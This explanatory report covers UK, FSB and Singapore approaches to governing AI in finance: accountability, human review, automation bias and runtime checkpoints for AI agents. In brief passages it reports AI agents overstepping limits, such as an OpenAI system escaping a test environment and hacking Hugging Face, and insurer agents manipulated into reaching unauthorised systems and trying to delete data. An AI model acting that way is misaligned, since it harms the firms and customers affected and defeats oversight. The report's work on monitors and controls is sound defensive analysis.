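The FCA published its examples, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. They include 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech the same day, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026).

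Several of the failures concerned who was in charge. National Law Review reports that some firms deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a new use of AI, so their records were incomplete. For example, if a fraud desk switched on its AI agent in March and appointed someone to oversee it in June, no one would have accepted responsibility for the freezes it made in those three months.

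Some firms also accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them, more than three years after the PRA fined Abarca for much the same thing. One firm had to redesign a product because the AI model behind it had been retired. The Paypers adds that some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed, and that the FCA thinks many firms are underinvesting in governance.

The examples of good practice describe what a senior manager should do. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises them as follows:

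- Senior managers are accountable for AI within their own business areas and own its risks from the design stage.
- They do not need to master the technical detail, but they must understand the system well enough to oversee and challenge its use.
- The board sets the firm's AI strategy and the level of risk it will accept, and regularly receives information about results.
- Compliance, risk and audit staff have the expertise to challenge AI systems and the authority to intervene.

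### Whether this met the committee's request

The October publication met the committee's deadline but fulfilled only part of its request. Its position on who is accountable is reasonable, since each senior manager answers for the AI in their own area. Some cases are still difficult, such as Ms Reid's agent, which belongs to several areas, but a bank can settle those by setting out in its managers' statements of responsibilities how responsibility is divided.

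The FCA has not settled how much assurance a senior manager needs. It created no new requirements and did not prescribe a single model for firms to follow. "Sufficient understanding" and "reasonable steps" are sensible standards, but managers already had those words and did not know what they required, which is why the committee had asked. In *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the findings do little to clarify regulatory expectations.

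Suppose the bank tests its fraud agent on 300 past alerts about honest customers, and the agent freezes none of their accounts. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would still pass this test about 5% of the time, so the bank can be only about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If the agent handles 999 alerts about honest customers each month, as in the earlier example, it could wrongly freeze about ten accounts a month. If it made no mistakes in a test of 3,000 alerts, that figure would fall to about one.

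Whether the executive acted reasonably in approving the agent after 300 tests depends on how quickly the bank reverses mistakes, how much fraud the agent prevents and what else the executive did. The FCA has not published a worked case showing how it weighs these factors.

The FCA has some good reasons not to set a numerical threshold. Any fixed number would suit some systems badly, and firms might treat it as a target and stop thinking once they reached it. Rusu also promised to update the examples as the technology develops. But the FCA could describe a few complete cases, including what evidence the senior manager had and whether it was enough, without turning them into rules.

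On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which goes a little further. Firms must be able to show that they understand their systems, how much autonomy those systems have, and the controls needed "in real time and in stress situations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. This also applies to systems built by suppliers, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Managers can now see which subjects they need evidence on, but still not how strong the evidence has to be.

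### The case for personal liability

Shareholders bear a fine on the bank, but a personal penalty falls on someone who could have delayed the AI system's launch. The prospect of a personal penalty may also change behaviour before anything goes wrong, because executives who expect to be questioned later have a reason to ask questions now and record the answers.

Some evidence suggests that the regime changes behaviour. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. However, firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and the survey did not measure whether they made fewer mistakes. The small number of penalties also weakens the deterrent. An executive who expects that regulators will almost never pursue anyone, and that a case would take five years and cost £81,620, could care more about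 a bonus for launching on time.

### Vouching for a system that nobody can explain

One objection is that a manager can't honestly vouch for a system whose decisions they can't explain. Even the engineers who build a large language model often can't say why it gave a particular answer. If the fraud agent misjudges Ms Reid, the chief operating officer could not have predicted it.

The usual reply is that executives have always answered for decisions they could not inspect. A chief operating officer can't explain how each of 400 fraud clerks reaches a decision, but does answer for the clerks' training, the limits on their authority and the review of their work. The case against Abarca followed the same logic, as it concerned his checks on SABIS and not his knowledge of the code.

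A flawed AI agent can make the same mistake with every similar customer at once, whereas four hundred clerks make different mistakes on different days, and their colleagues may notice. Banks also have long experience with badly trained clerks but much less with agents in unfamiliar situations. Infosecurity Magazine reports that agents without proper safeguards have gained access to sensitive systems and data, even while pursuing legitimate aims.

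A manager who can't get good evidence about how an AI agent behaves can still decide what it is allowed to do. They could let it investigate accounts but not freeze them, limit freezes to a few hours, or cap the number per day. Because the lack of evidence is a reason to give the agent less power, it is a poor excuse for a manager who gave it more.

The objection is stronger as a worry about incentives. A manager risks a personal penalty if an agent harms customers, but probably not for rejecting an agent that would have prevented thefts. Managers may therefore reject useful systems or commission long reports mainly to protect themselves. Vague standards make both more likely, because a manager who doesn't know how much evidence is enough will either collect far too much or give up.

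### The moral crumple zone

The other objection is that the regime blames someone for a design they did not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed this idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that a human operator in a complex automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

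One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and much of the blame fell on them. Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, suddenly had to take over.

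In Elish's examples, blame falls on the people closest to the machine. At Ms Reid's bank, that person is the operator on the fraud desk, who did not choose the agent or set its permissions and may have had a minute to look at each case. The senior managers regime shifts responsibility towards an executive with a budget and the power to say no, which gives junior staff some protection from becoming crumple zones.

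An executive can still end up in the same position. They might inherit an agent that a predecessor approved, and a supplier might then replace the underlying model without telling the bank. A regional bank has little power to dictate terms to one of the world's largest technology companies. A separate UK regime for critical suppliers lets regulators oversee some of these companies directly, but only after the Treasury has designated them.

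The law gives such an executive some protection, because the regulator must prove they failed to do what someone in their position could reasonably have done. They could not have prevented the supplier's update, but they could have asked for a contractual right to notice of changes, which the FCA recommends firms consider. They could also have monitored the agent closely enough to spot a jump in freezes and kept a way of working without it. If they had done these things and the agent still failed, they should not be liable.

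That protection is weaker in practice. An investigation can damage a career even if it ends without a penalty, and the 30% discount encourages people to settle before a tribunal can examine the regulator's view. The regulator also judges the manager's decisions after a failure, when the warnings are easier to see.

Abarca is a poor example of a crumple zone. Sabadell had set the original goal of migrating by the end of 2017, SABIS was responsible for the testing, and other people at TSB approved the move. But he ran the programme, had already helped to delay it once, and could have questioned the letter. The regulators had also fined TSB four months earlier, so the case against him did not replace one against the bank.

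A bank can reduce the risk of creating a crumple zone by comparing each manager's statement of responsibilities with their actual powers. The person named for the fraud agent should be able to see the supplier's test results, delay the launch, reduce the agent's permissions and have it switched off, even at night or on a holiday. If they need someone else's approval to do these things, the bank has named the wrong person.

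Regulators could make the same comparison when they approve a manager or after something goes wrong. Rusu's speech suggests that they may get more chances to make it early. According to Legal 500, the FCA confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If a bank reports that its agent nearly froze 300 accounts by mistake, the FCA can ask the named manager what they changed, and the manager can no longer claim that a second incident was unforeseeable.

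## Human approval of AI decisions and how well it works

A senior manager who doesn't trust an AI agent to freeze accounts on its own can require a clerk to approve every freeze. This arrangement, called a human in the loop, is probably the most familiar safeguard for automated decisions. It works only if the clerk notices the agent's mistakes, and experiments suggest that reviewers miss many of them. Checking every decision also takes a lot of staff time.

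The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has written the broadest guidance on when banks should use human approval and what they can use instead. It published a draft on 10 June 2026 and the final text on 15 October.

### The FSB's twelve practices

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) recommends twelve practices for banks, insurers and other financial institutions. Four concern the whole organisation. Leaders should match the use of AI to the firm's strategy and risk appetite, make clear who is responsible, add AI to the existing risk management system, and update these arrangements as the technology changes.

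The other eight apply to each use of AI. A firm should assess the risks before and after launch, choose a suitable system, keep its data accurate and secure, and understand how the system produces its results. It should also test performance, provide human oversight, defend against cyberattacks and manage its dependence on suppliers.

The practices are voluntary, and the FSB called its draft a "menu". Its decisions are not legally binding and it can't penalise a bank that ignores the guidance, so any consequences would have to come from national supervisors. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expected the draft to influence those supervisors.

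Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve also chairs the FSB committee responsible for this work, according to the address on a comment letter from the financial trade association GFMA (2026). The Federal Reserve's April guidance on models leaves out AI agents, so banks supervised by the Federal Reserve can find more advice on overseeing agents in the FSB's voluntary practices.

### Six forms of oversight

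In its June draft, the FSB described six common forms of human oversight:

| Form | What people do | Example or use in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from AI that helps them monitor performance | Firms with many AI systems to watch |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A chatbot that hands frustrated customers to staff |
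| Human in command | Decide how much freedom the AI has and set its limits | Highly autonomous systems, such as agents |
| Kill switch | Stop the AI or restrict what it can do | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and correct mistakes | Customers who appeal against a refused loan |

A bank can combine automatic holds with human approval. The FSB suggested human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, but a fraud desk needs both. If Ms Reid's £18,000 had been stolen, a thief could have moved it while the alert waited for a clerk. The bank could let the agent hold a payment for two hours and require a clerk's approval for anything longer. An honest customer would then wait two hours instead of nine days, and the clerk would have time to read the file.

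The FSB also distinguished meaningful oversight from box-ticking. The people responsible need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A clerk on the fraud desk has the ability if she can see the transactions and the agent's steps, not just a score of 0.87. She has the authority if she can release the account without asking the head of fraud operations, and the incentive if her appraisal depends on the quality of her decisions as well as how many alerts she closes. Many review desks would probably fail at least one of these tests.

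The FSB said staff who monitor a system after launch should not have helped design it, and that firms should record who is responsible at each stage. A firm that buys a system should ask whether the supplier built it so that people can oversee it effectively.

The draft also covered agents that handle money. Firms could require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, and could prevent agents from using payment systems directly. They could also record an agent's intermediate steps and look for signs that it is using more data than it needs. Such a record would have revealed the search that Ms Reid's agent ran on the stranger.

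### What changed between June and October

According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final text because of feedback on the draft, growing interest from financial institutions, and the distinct risks that agents create. Policymakers had also become more worried after a series of incidents, including one in July in which an OpenAI system escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

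| Subject | Draft, June 2026 | Final text, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When an agent needs approval | At "appropriate checkpoints", such as high-risk actions or steps outside its original task | When it meets clear triggers that the firm has set according to risk |
| Higher-risk uses | Oversight that suits the risk | More intensive human oversight is "critical" |
| How to think about agents | Adapt personnel controls to treat them as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that they do not reason like humans |

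According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the final text keeps the general principle that the intensity of oversight should depend on how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use is.

The new wording on triggers is an improvement because someone can check compliance with it. Suppose the bank writes that its fraud agent must ask a clerk before it freezes any account for more than two hours, freezes an account that receives wages, or consults a source that is not on an approved list. An auditor can count how many of last month's freezes broke one of these rules. It would be much harder to decide whether the bank had put its checkpoints in "appropriate" places.

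Many systems can report a confidence score, and a bank may be tempted to use it as the trigger for review, sending only the doubtful cases to a clerk. But if the agent is confident that Ms Reid is passing on stolen money, no clerk sees her case. A trigger based on the length of the freeze would catch it, because it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

The bank also has to enforce the triggers with software that the agent can't bypass. DIGIT describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer tested its AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. An instruction to ask for permission first would not be much protection against an agent that had been manipulated.

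The phrase "synthetic employees" made some sense. Banks already give each employee an identity, limited access to systems and a manager, and remove the access when the employee leaves. All of this is useful for agents too, and the FSB had separately advised firms to give each agent its own identifier.

A manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may expect it to share assumptions that nobody wrote down. A new clerk told to stop stolen money from leaving the bank understands that she shouldn't lock out a thousand honest customers to do it, but an agent with the same goal may treat a freeze as the safe choice whenever it is unsure. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. An employee's past conduct is also a fairly good guide to her future conduct, whereas an agent can change when it gets new tools or prompts, as the FSB notes in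 a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a bank's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. A reviewer spends three minutes on each case and catches 60% of the errors in the cases she checks. The bank could have reviewers check all the decisions, a random tenth, or a tenth chosen by triggers. In the table, the tenth chosen by triggers contains half of all the errors.

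| What reviewers check | Errors among those cases | Errors stopped | Errors that get through | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 20 | 12 | 188 | 50 |
| A tenth chosen by triggers | 100 | 60 | 140 | 50 |
| Everything | 200 | 120 | 80 | 500 |

Reviewing every decision would take more than 70 full-time staff, which could use up much of the bank's savings from automation. Even then, 80 customers a day would be affected by a mistake that a person had approved.

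Reviewing the random tenth also takes a little over four hours for each error stopped. With triggers, that falls to 50 minutes. This is the strongest argument for the FSB's approach, but it depends on an assumption about the triggers that a bank would have to test. If they were no better than chance, the bank would again stop only 12 errors.

Reviewers also reverse some correct decisions. If they do this in 1% of correct cases, reviewing every decision stops 120 errors and creates 98 new ones, a net reduction of 22. Reviewing only the tenth of decisions selected by triggers would create nine new errors. The new errors may be less serious than the old ones, but a bank that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will overestimate the benefit of review.

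A random sample is still useful because it measures how often the system is wrong. If reviewers normally find 12 errors in 1,000 random cases and one day find 30, the true error rate has probably risen from about 2% to about 5%, and someone should investigate. A rise is harder to detect in cases chosen by triggers, because the number of errors among them also depends on the triggers. A bank therefore has good reason to spend most of its review time on risky cases and some on random ones.

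The AI's measured error rate depends on how many of its errors reviewers catch. If they get tired and start catching 30% of errors instead of 60%, they will find about six errors per 1,000 cases instead of 12. A manager who doesn't know that reviewers are missing more errors will conclude that the AI's error rate has halved.

### Why reviewers accept bad advice

The 60% in the example is invented, and real figures vary widely between tasks. People who review a machine's proposals tend to trust them too much, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

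*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one.

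Human oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Decisions showed less gender bias when the advice came from the fair system, although the professionals' own prejudices still influenced them. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that staff need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

An experiment can't fully reproduce a loan desk, where a reviewer may know the local employers or worry about a complaint. But the main result is plausible because reviewers at a loan desk also see one application at a time, so they are hardly better able to spot bias than the Apple Card customers were.

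Reviewers can also abandon a correct judgement because the AI disagrees. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a study in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice containing deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. All of the doctors had taken a course on using AI, so training did not remove the problem. The study was small and concerned medicine, but doctors diagnosing patients probably have more expertise, and more reason to be careful, than clerks working through fraud alerts.

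The design of the review task also affects how well people catch AI errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI. Requiring some of them to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. On many review desks, approving a decision takes one click while rejecting it requires a written explanation, and the experiment suggests that this encourages people to approve. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, so a bank may be making a mistake if it staffs its review desk with people enthusiastic about AI.

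Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewing a bank customer's file is a different task, but if the same pattern holds, reviewers will miss a larger share of the AI's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer. A bank that measured its reviewers' catch rate during a pilot, when the system made many mistakes, should not assume that the rate will stay the same after the developers have fixed most of them.

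Human reviewers can still improve decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. A clerk is therefore most useful for decisions on which she knows something the AI doesn't, such as what a customer said on the phone.

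### The test for rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping is approval without real examination. In its June draft, the FSB suggested that firms analyse their reviewers' decisions and investigate when reviewers consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, or when they override the agent in ways that suggest it is pursuing the wrong goal across many cases.

The first pattern is easy to measure but hard to interpret. In the example above, 98% of decisions are right, so a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors would approve 98.8%, and one who approves without checking would approve 100%. At 140 cases a day, the reviewer who catches 60% of errors would reject nothing on about 18% of days, so one day without a rejection is weak evidence that she has stopped checking. A five-day week without a rejection (700 cases) would be very unlikely unless she had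 stopped.

The test gets much weaker as the AI improves. If only one decision in a thousand is wrong, the same reviewer would override nothing in about two weeks out of three, just like someone who approves everything without checking. Reviewers who know about the test can also pass it by rejecting a few cases at random, which would hurt customers without catching errors.

A better test is to mix 50 decisions that the bank knows to be wrong into a reviewer's work over a month. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would reject about 30 of them, and one who approves everything would reject none. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. The planted decisions must not affect real customers, and they should resemble the mistakes the AI makes, though the bank won't know about all of those. Planting errors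 may also keep reviewers alert, because they see errors more often.

The time spent on each case is another useful sign. If a case takes three minutes to review properly and someone approves 600 in a seven-hour shift, she has spent an average of 42 seconds on each. The cause may be the workload her manager set, in which case disciplining her would not help.

Banks can also ask reviewers to make their own decision before they see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In their experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Deciding first also takes longer, so a bank might use it only for the longest freezes or the largest loans and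 accept quicker checks elsewhere.

A reviewer who approves AI decisions without properly checking them is in the position Elish described, because her name is on a decision she had little real power to change. The FSB's test would identify her, but the person who set her targets is often more responsible. A manager who receives the test results should therefore also have to report them to someone outside the fraud desk, such as the risk specialists.

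### Accountability for the whole system

Regulators in several countries seem to be moving away from human approval of each AI decision. The FSB's list includes an arrangement in which people in command set an agent's limits without seeing its individual decisions. In its draft, the FSB also accepted that software may do most of the monitoring in some cases, but said that firms and individuals still "retain ultimate accountability". The FCA takes a similar approach in the UK through the senior managers regime.

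Fixing an AI system may often be cheaper than catching its mistakes one at a time. To take invented figures, suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a manager can spend 500 hours of staff time a day on reducing its errors. Reviewing every decision would stop at most 120 errors. Spending the same time on better data, narrower permissions and testing might reduce the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, which would prevent 150. This approach also places responsibility for the whole system on someone with the power to change it, which a reviewer usually lacks.

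In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that staff must be free to disagree with the algorithm, and some required meaningful human involvement. Green argued from research on human judgement that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them.

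Green thought human oversight policies could do harm. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, which shifts blame for mistakes from the people who chose the algorithm to the staff who use it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public would review this justification before the agency could go ahead.

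Green wrote about governments, and the public has no vote on a bank's fraud system. But a bank supervisor could apply part of his idea by asking any bank that cites human review as a safeguard for measurements of how often its reviewers catch the AI's errors. A bank that has never measured this should get little credit for having reviewers.

A good objection to relying on overall accountability is that a senior manager answers for totals, and a system can have excellent totals while treating a few people very badly. If the bank cuts its error rate to 0.5%, it still makes 50 wrong decisions a day. The manager could reasonably call that a success, even though no person had reviewed any of those 50 cases. A penalty against the manager years later would not help Ms Reid pay her rent.

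Overall accountability also depends on people reviewing individual decisions, because the manager needs their judgments of whether those decisions were right to estimate the error rate. If a bank stops these reviews because the totals look good, it will eventually be unable to tell whether they are still good. Staff who no longer investigate cases also lose the skill, which DIGIT notes is among the risks of AI listed by the FSB.

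A bank can therefore use both approaches. For most decisions, it makes sense to rely on a manager who is accountable for the system and has evidence from random samples. Approval in advance is justified for decisions that do serious harm and are hard to undo, as long as the bank gives reviewers enough time and tests them. Those decisions include a nine-day freeze but probably not a two-hour hold on one payment.

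Customers whose cases nobody reviewed need a quick appeal to a person who can reverse the decision and did not approve it. The FSB lists appeals as a form of oversight, and they cost less than reviewing every decision because staff examine only the cases that customers dispute. But some customers won't appeal because they don't know that software made the decision, and others will give up after an hour on the phone. If a quarter of the 200 wronged customers appealed and the bank decided every appeal correctly, it would correct 50 errors a day and leave 150 in place.

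## Software that monitors AI agents

A clerk who needs three minutes per case can't keep up with an agent that makes thousands of payments overnight. Erik P, an individual who replied to the Financial Stability Board's June draft, noted that the Board had accepted that live human monitoring of agents becomes impractical at scale. He wanted each action itself to be checked, as at a cash machine, where the card and PIN are checked before a withdrawal goes ahead and the record is used later to settle who owes what.

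Banks are starting to build checks like this for AI agents. The Board considers people accountable even when software does the monitoring, so someone also has to check the software.

### Singapore's framework and guidelines

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial supervisor, published a design for such a check in a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" means while the agent is working. Eight companies, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa, helped write the paper, according to Boksic (2026) in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*. Treblle sells software that monitors traffic between systems, so Boksic has an interest in concluding that banks need more of it, but he quotes the paper in useful detail.

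According to the paper, banks' validators test a system before launch and auditors examine it afterwards, but nobody checks an action when the system takes it. SAFR puts a checkpoint between each decision by an agent and its execution.

SAFR is voluntary. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't anticipate future guidance. MAS set out its expectations in its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, which it issued on 7 October 2026 after a consultation that began in November 2025. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and the parts on testing, monitoring and other controls apply a year later.

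The guidelines expect each institution to keep an inventory of its AI uses and the people accountable for them, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Institutions also have to assess each use by how much harm poor performance could do and how much autonomy the system has. A tool that proofreads emails needs only basic policies, while one that decides on loans needs much stronger controls.

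MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would help, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Until then, banks in Singapore are subject to general expectations that cover their agents, and can use a voluntary design for checking them.

### One payment through the checkpoint

Suppose a bank runs an agent that pays invoices for a furniture company. The agent matches a timber supplier's invoice for S$18,400 to an order and proposes to pay it.

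Under SAFR, the agent must first file a "governance envelope". Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Here the envelope would contain the amount, the payee's account, the order number and a list of the files the agent opened.

The checkpoint then looks up the agent in a registry before evaluating anything else. If the agent has no entry, the checkpoint stops the payment. The lookup works only if the bank can tell its agents apart. Boksic points out that a registry doesn't help if an agent and a developer testing the same system look identical in the bank's logs.

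Next comes a comparison with the agent's permissions. SAFR calls the rulebook a controls repository, and the rules in it can come from the bank's policies, regulation, the terms of a product or the customer's own instructions. MAS is setting up a trial of agents that manage companies' cash, in which the company will set the agent's mandate and the bank will set the controls, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. If the furniture company and its bank divided the work in the same way, the rules might look like this:

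| Rule | Who set it | Result for this payment |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is on the approved list | Company | Passes |
| The payment is no more than S$20,000 | Company | Passes |
| The day's payments total no more than S$150,000 | Bank | Passes, at S$96,000 |
| The supplier's bank details are at least 30 days old | Bank | Fails, because they changed six days ago |

A component called the disposition engine then denies the payment, escalates it to a person, allows it, or allows it but flags it for monitoring. Boksic lists five factors that affect the choice: how easily the bank could reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly a mistake would hurt the customer, how sensitive the matter is for regulators, and how unusual the action is. The engine escalates this payment because a transfer to a new account is hard to reverse.

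Another rule could deal with duplicate payments. King Yew C, who also replied to the Financial Stability Board, warned that a defect that appears only occasionally when people do the work can repeat until something stops the machine. Under the proposed remedy, the agent attaches a unique key to every payment instruction, and the receiving system records the key with the result. If the agent loses its connection and sends the instruction again, the system can recognise the key and avoid paying twice.

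### The escalation and the record

SAFR criticises banks' usual practice of escalating problems through "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors. Knight Capital's 97 unread emails were an extreme example.

In the invented case, the escalation goes to a named payments officer, who has two hours to reply and can see the envelope and the rule that the payment failed. The bank has to decide in advance what happens if she doesn't reply. If the payment stays on hold, a genuine supplier might wait for its money, but the company won't lose S$18,400 because she missed the deadline. Here she phones the supplier on the number in the original contract and learns that it never changed its bank, so she rejects the payment.

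The checkpoint writes each decision to an audit log that the bank can add to but can't alter without leaving a trace. According to Boksic, the log must contain the envelope, the agent's mandate, the outcome and its basis, the rules applied, and the time spent at each stage. The timings would help an auditor spot rubber-stamping.

That list doesn't include the person who wrote each rule. Suppose the bank had set the limit for new bank details at five days instead of 30, and the payment had gone through. The log would show that the payment passed every rule, and the obvious question would be who chose five days. The inventory in MAS's guidelines should name somebody accountable for the agent, but the bank would also need to record who approved each rule.

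The log is supposed to be independent of anyone with an interest in how people later describe the events. How independent it is may depend on how the bank installs the checks. Fintech News Singapore describes two options. In one, the agent produces the record before each action. In the other, a gateway intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends to other systems. A gateway relies less on the agent's account, though it probably captures fewer of the agent's reasons.

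### Withdrawing an agent's access

Suppose the officer finds that the agent has proposed three more payments to recently changed accounts, and she wants to stop the agent. Suspending its registry entry should block its next action, whatever the other rules allow, because the identity check comes first. She would still have to trace any payments that had already gone out.

Withdrawing access is harder when the agent belongs to a customer. Some people give personal AI agents the login details for their bank accounts. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised against this on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. The bank can't tell whether such an agent has the customer's full authority or is following their instructions. The bank also can't withdraw the agent's access separately, because the agent uses the customer's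 own.

MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol for the next phase of SAFR. Through it, the bank would learn the agent's identity, whom it represents, what it may do, and where it comes from. The bank could then give the agent its own channel, and presumably close that channel without locking out the customer.

Until such a channel exists, who bears a loss can depend on when a customer withdraws her agent's authority. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a user who gives her credentials to an agent is responsible under US law for what follows, unless she had told the bank that she had revoked the agent's access or the bank broke its own security procedures. A customer who dismisses her agent on Monday but tells the bank on Thursday could therefore be liable for three days of payments.

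According to The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*, JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted outside agents, and some banks are changing their terms to make users responsible for what their agents do. Chia asked who bears responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions, and Singapore hasn't settled the question. Making customers bear all the responsibility would be a poor answer, because only the bank can build the checkpoint, and it needs a reason to build a good one.

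Ravi Menon, who ran MAS before Chia, says in The Business Times' *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026) that users should never give an agent standing access to anything it could use to do damage it can't undo. For the furniture company, that might mean the agent's permission to pay expires every evening.

### Fixed rules and AI judges

SAFR separates generic controls from AI-specific ones. Generic controls, such as authorisation checks and spending limits, are fixed rules that give the same result every time. AI-specific controls assess things like the quality of the agent's evidence, and their results are often probabilistic. For example, a second AI system can read the invoice and the order and estimate whether they justify the payment.

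A payment ceiling of S$20,000 blocks a payment of S$20,001 every time, and an auditor can confirm this in a minute. But it lets through a fake S$9,000 invoice that bills a furniture company for marble. An AI judge might notice that the company has never bought marble before, but it might also miss this or reach a different conclusion on a second reading.

A bank that uses both should let the judge escalate a payment that the rules allow, but not approve one that they forbid. If the judge could approve forbidden payments, the ceiling would be only as reliable as the judge.

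The judge also creates extra work for staff. If the agent proposes 10,000 payments a day and the judge wrongly escalates 2% of them, staff have about 200 extra cases to check, which takes ten hours at three minutes each. The head of payments will be tempted to make the judge less strict. That may be the right decision, but it determines how many fake invoices get through, so a named person should make the decision and record the reason.

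### When both systems miss the same error

Suppose the payment agent looks for fraud before it proposes a payment and misses 10% of fake invoices, and the judge also misses 10%. The share of fakes that get past both is 1% (10% × 10%) only if the fakes the agent misses are no harder than others for the judge to spot.

Let *m* be the share of errors that each system misses, and *r* the correlation between their misses. When *r* is 0 the misses are unrelated, and when it is 1 both systems miss exactly the same cases. To find the share that both miss, score each system 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each system's average score is then *m*, and its variance is *m*(1−*m*). If we multiply the two scores for each case, the result is 1 only when both systems miss, so the average product is the share that both miss. An average product equals the product of the averages, *m*², plus the covariance,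 which is *r* times the variance when both variances are the same. Both systems therefore miss:

*m*² + *r*·*m*(1−*m*)

With *m* at 10%, the results are:

| Correlation (*r*) | Share of fakes that both miss | Fakes paid, out of 1,000 | Share of the agent's misses that the judge also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82 | 82% |
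| 1 | 10% | 100 | 100% |

If the correlation between the agent's misses and the judge's is 0.5, the judge catches 90% of all fakes but only 45% of those the agent misses. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 90% figure, although only the fakes the agent misses matter at that stage.

Correlation between misses matters even more when the systems are accurate. If each system misses only 1% of fakes and the misses are unrelated, one fake in 10,000 gets past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 50 in 10,000 do. A bank that assumed the misses were unrelated would underestimate its losses by a factor of about 50.

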